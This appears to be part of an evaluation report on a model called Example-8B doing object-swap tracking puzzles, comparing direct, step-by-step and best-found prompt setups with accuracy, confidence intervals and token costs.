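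| Marking rule | The option letter on the last line that begins with "Answer:"; if there is none, the reply counts as wrong |
| Funding | The testers have no connection with the developer |

The first two setups are common prompts that other models would get in the same form. The last is the best of the 12 prompts that the testers tried for this model.

| | Common prompt, direct | Common prompt, step by step | Best setup found |
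|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction after the puzzle | "Write only 'Answer:' and one letter." | "Think step by step. End with 'Answer:' and one letter." | "Think step by step. End with 'Answer:' and one letter." |
| Solved examples | none | none | two, listing who holds what after every swap |
| Replies per puzzle | 1 | 1 | 5, with a vote and ties broken at random |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Token limit per reply | 10 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
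| Average tokens written per puzzle | 4 | 540 | 3,050 |
| Replies without a readable answer | 0 of 500 | 9 of 500 | 21 of 2,500 |
| Puzzles right | 76 of 500 | 391 of 500 | 445 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 15.2% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| 95% interval | 12.1% to 18.3% | 74.6% to 81.8% | 86.3% to 91.7% |

With the best setup, single replies were right 82.6% of the time (2,065 of 2,500), so the vote added about 6 points. The testers calculated the interval for single replies, 80.2% to 85.0%, from the 500 averages per puzzle, because the five replies to each puzzle are not independent. Treating them as independent would have shrunk the margin of error from 2.4 points to 1.5.

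The results support this claim:

> Example-8B can track seven objects through seven swaps when it writes out its steps. It got 78% of new puzzles right without solved examples, and 89% with two examples and a vote over five answers. With the one direct prompt we tried, it did no better than guessing. We did not test longer sequences, other kinds of wording, tools or further training, so 89% is not an upper limit. We know of no easy way to raise that score by more than a few points without tools.

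The examples in the best setup demonstrate the method, so the 89% score alone couldn't show that the model would have found a method without help. The 78% score can show this because its prompt only told the model to think step by step. Someone who plans to ask each question once, with no examples, should expect accuracy near 78% on puzzles like these, while someone willing to pay for nearly six times as many output tokens can expect about 89% with the best setup.
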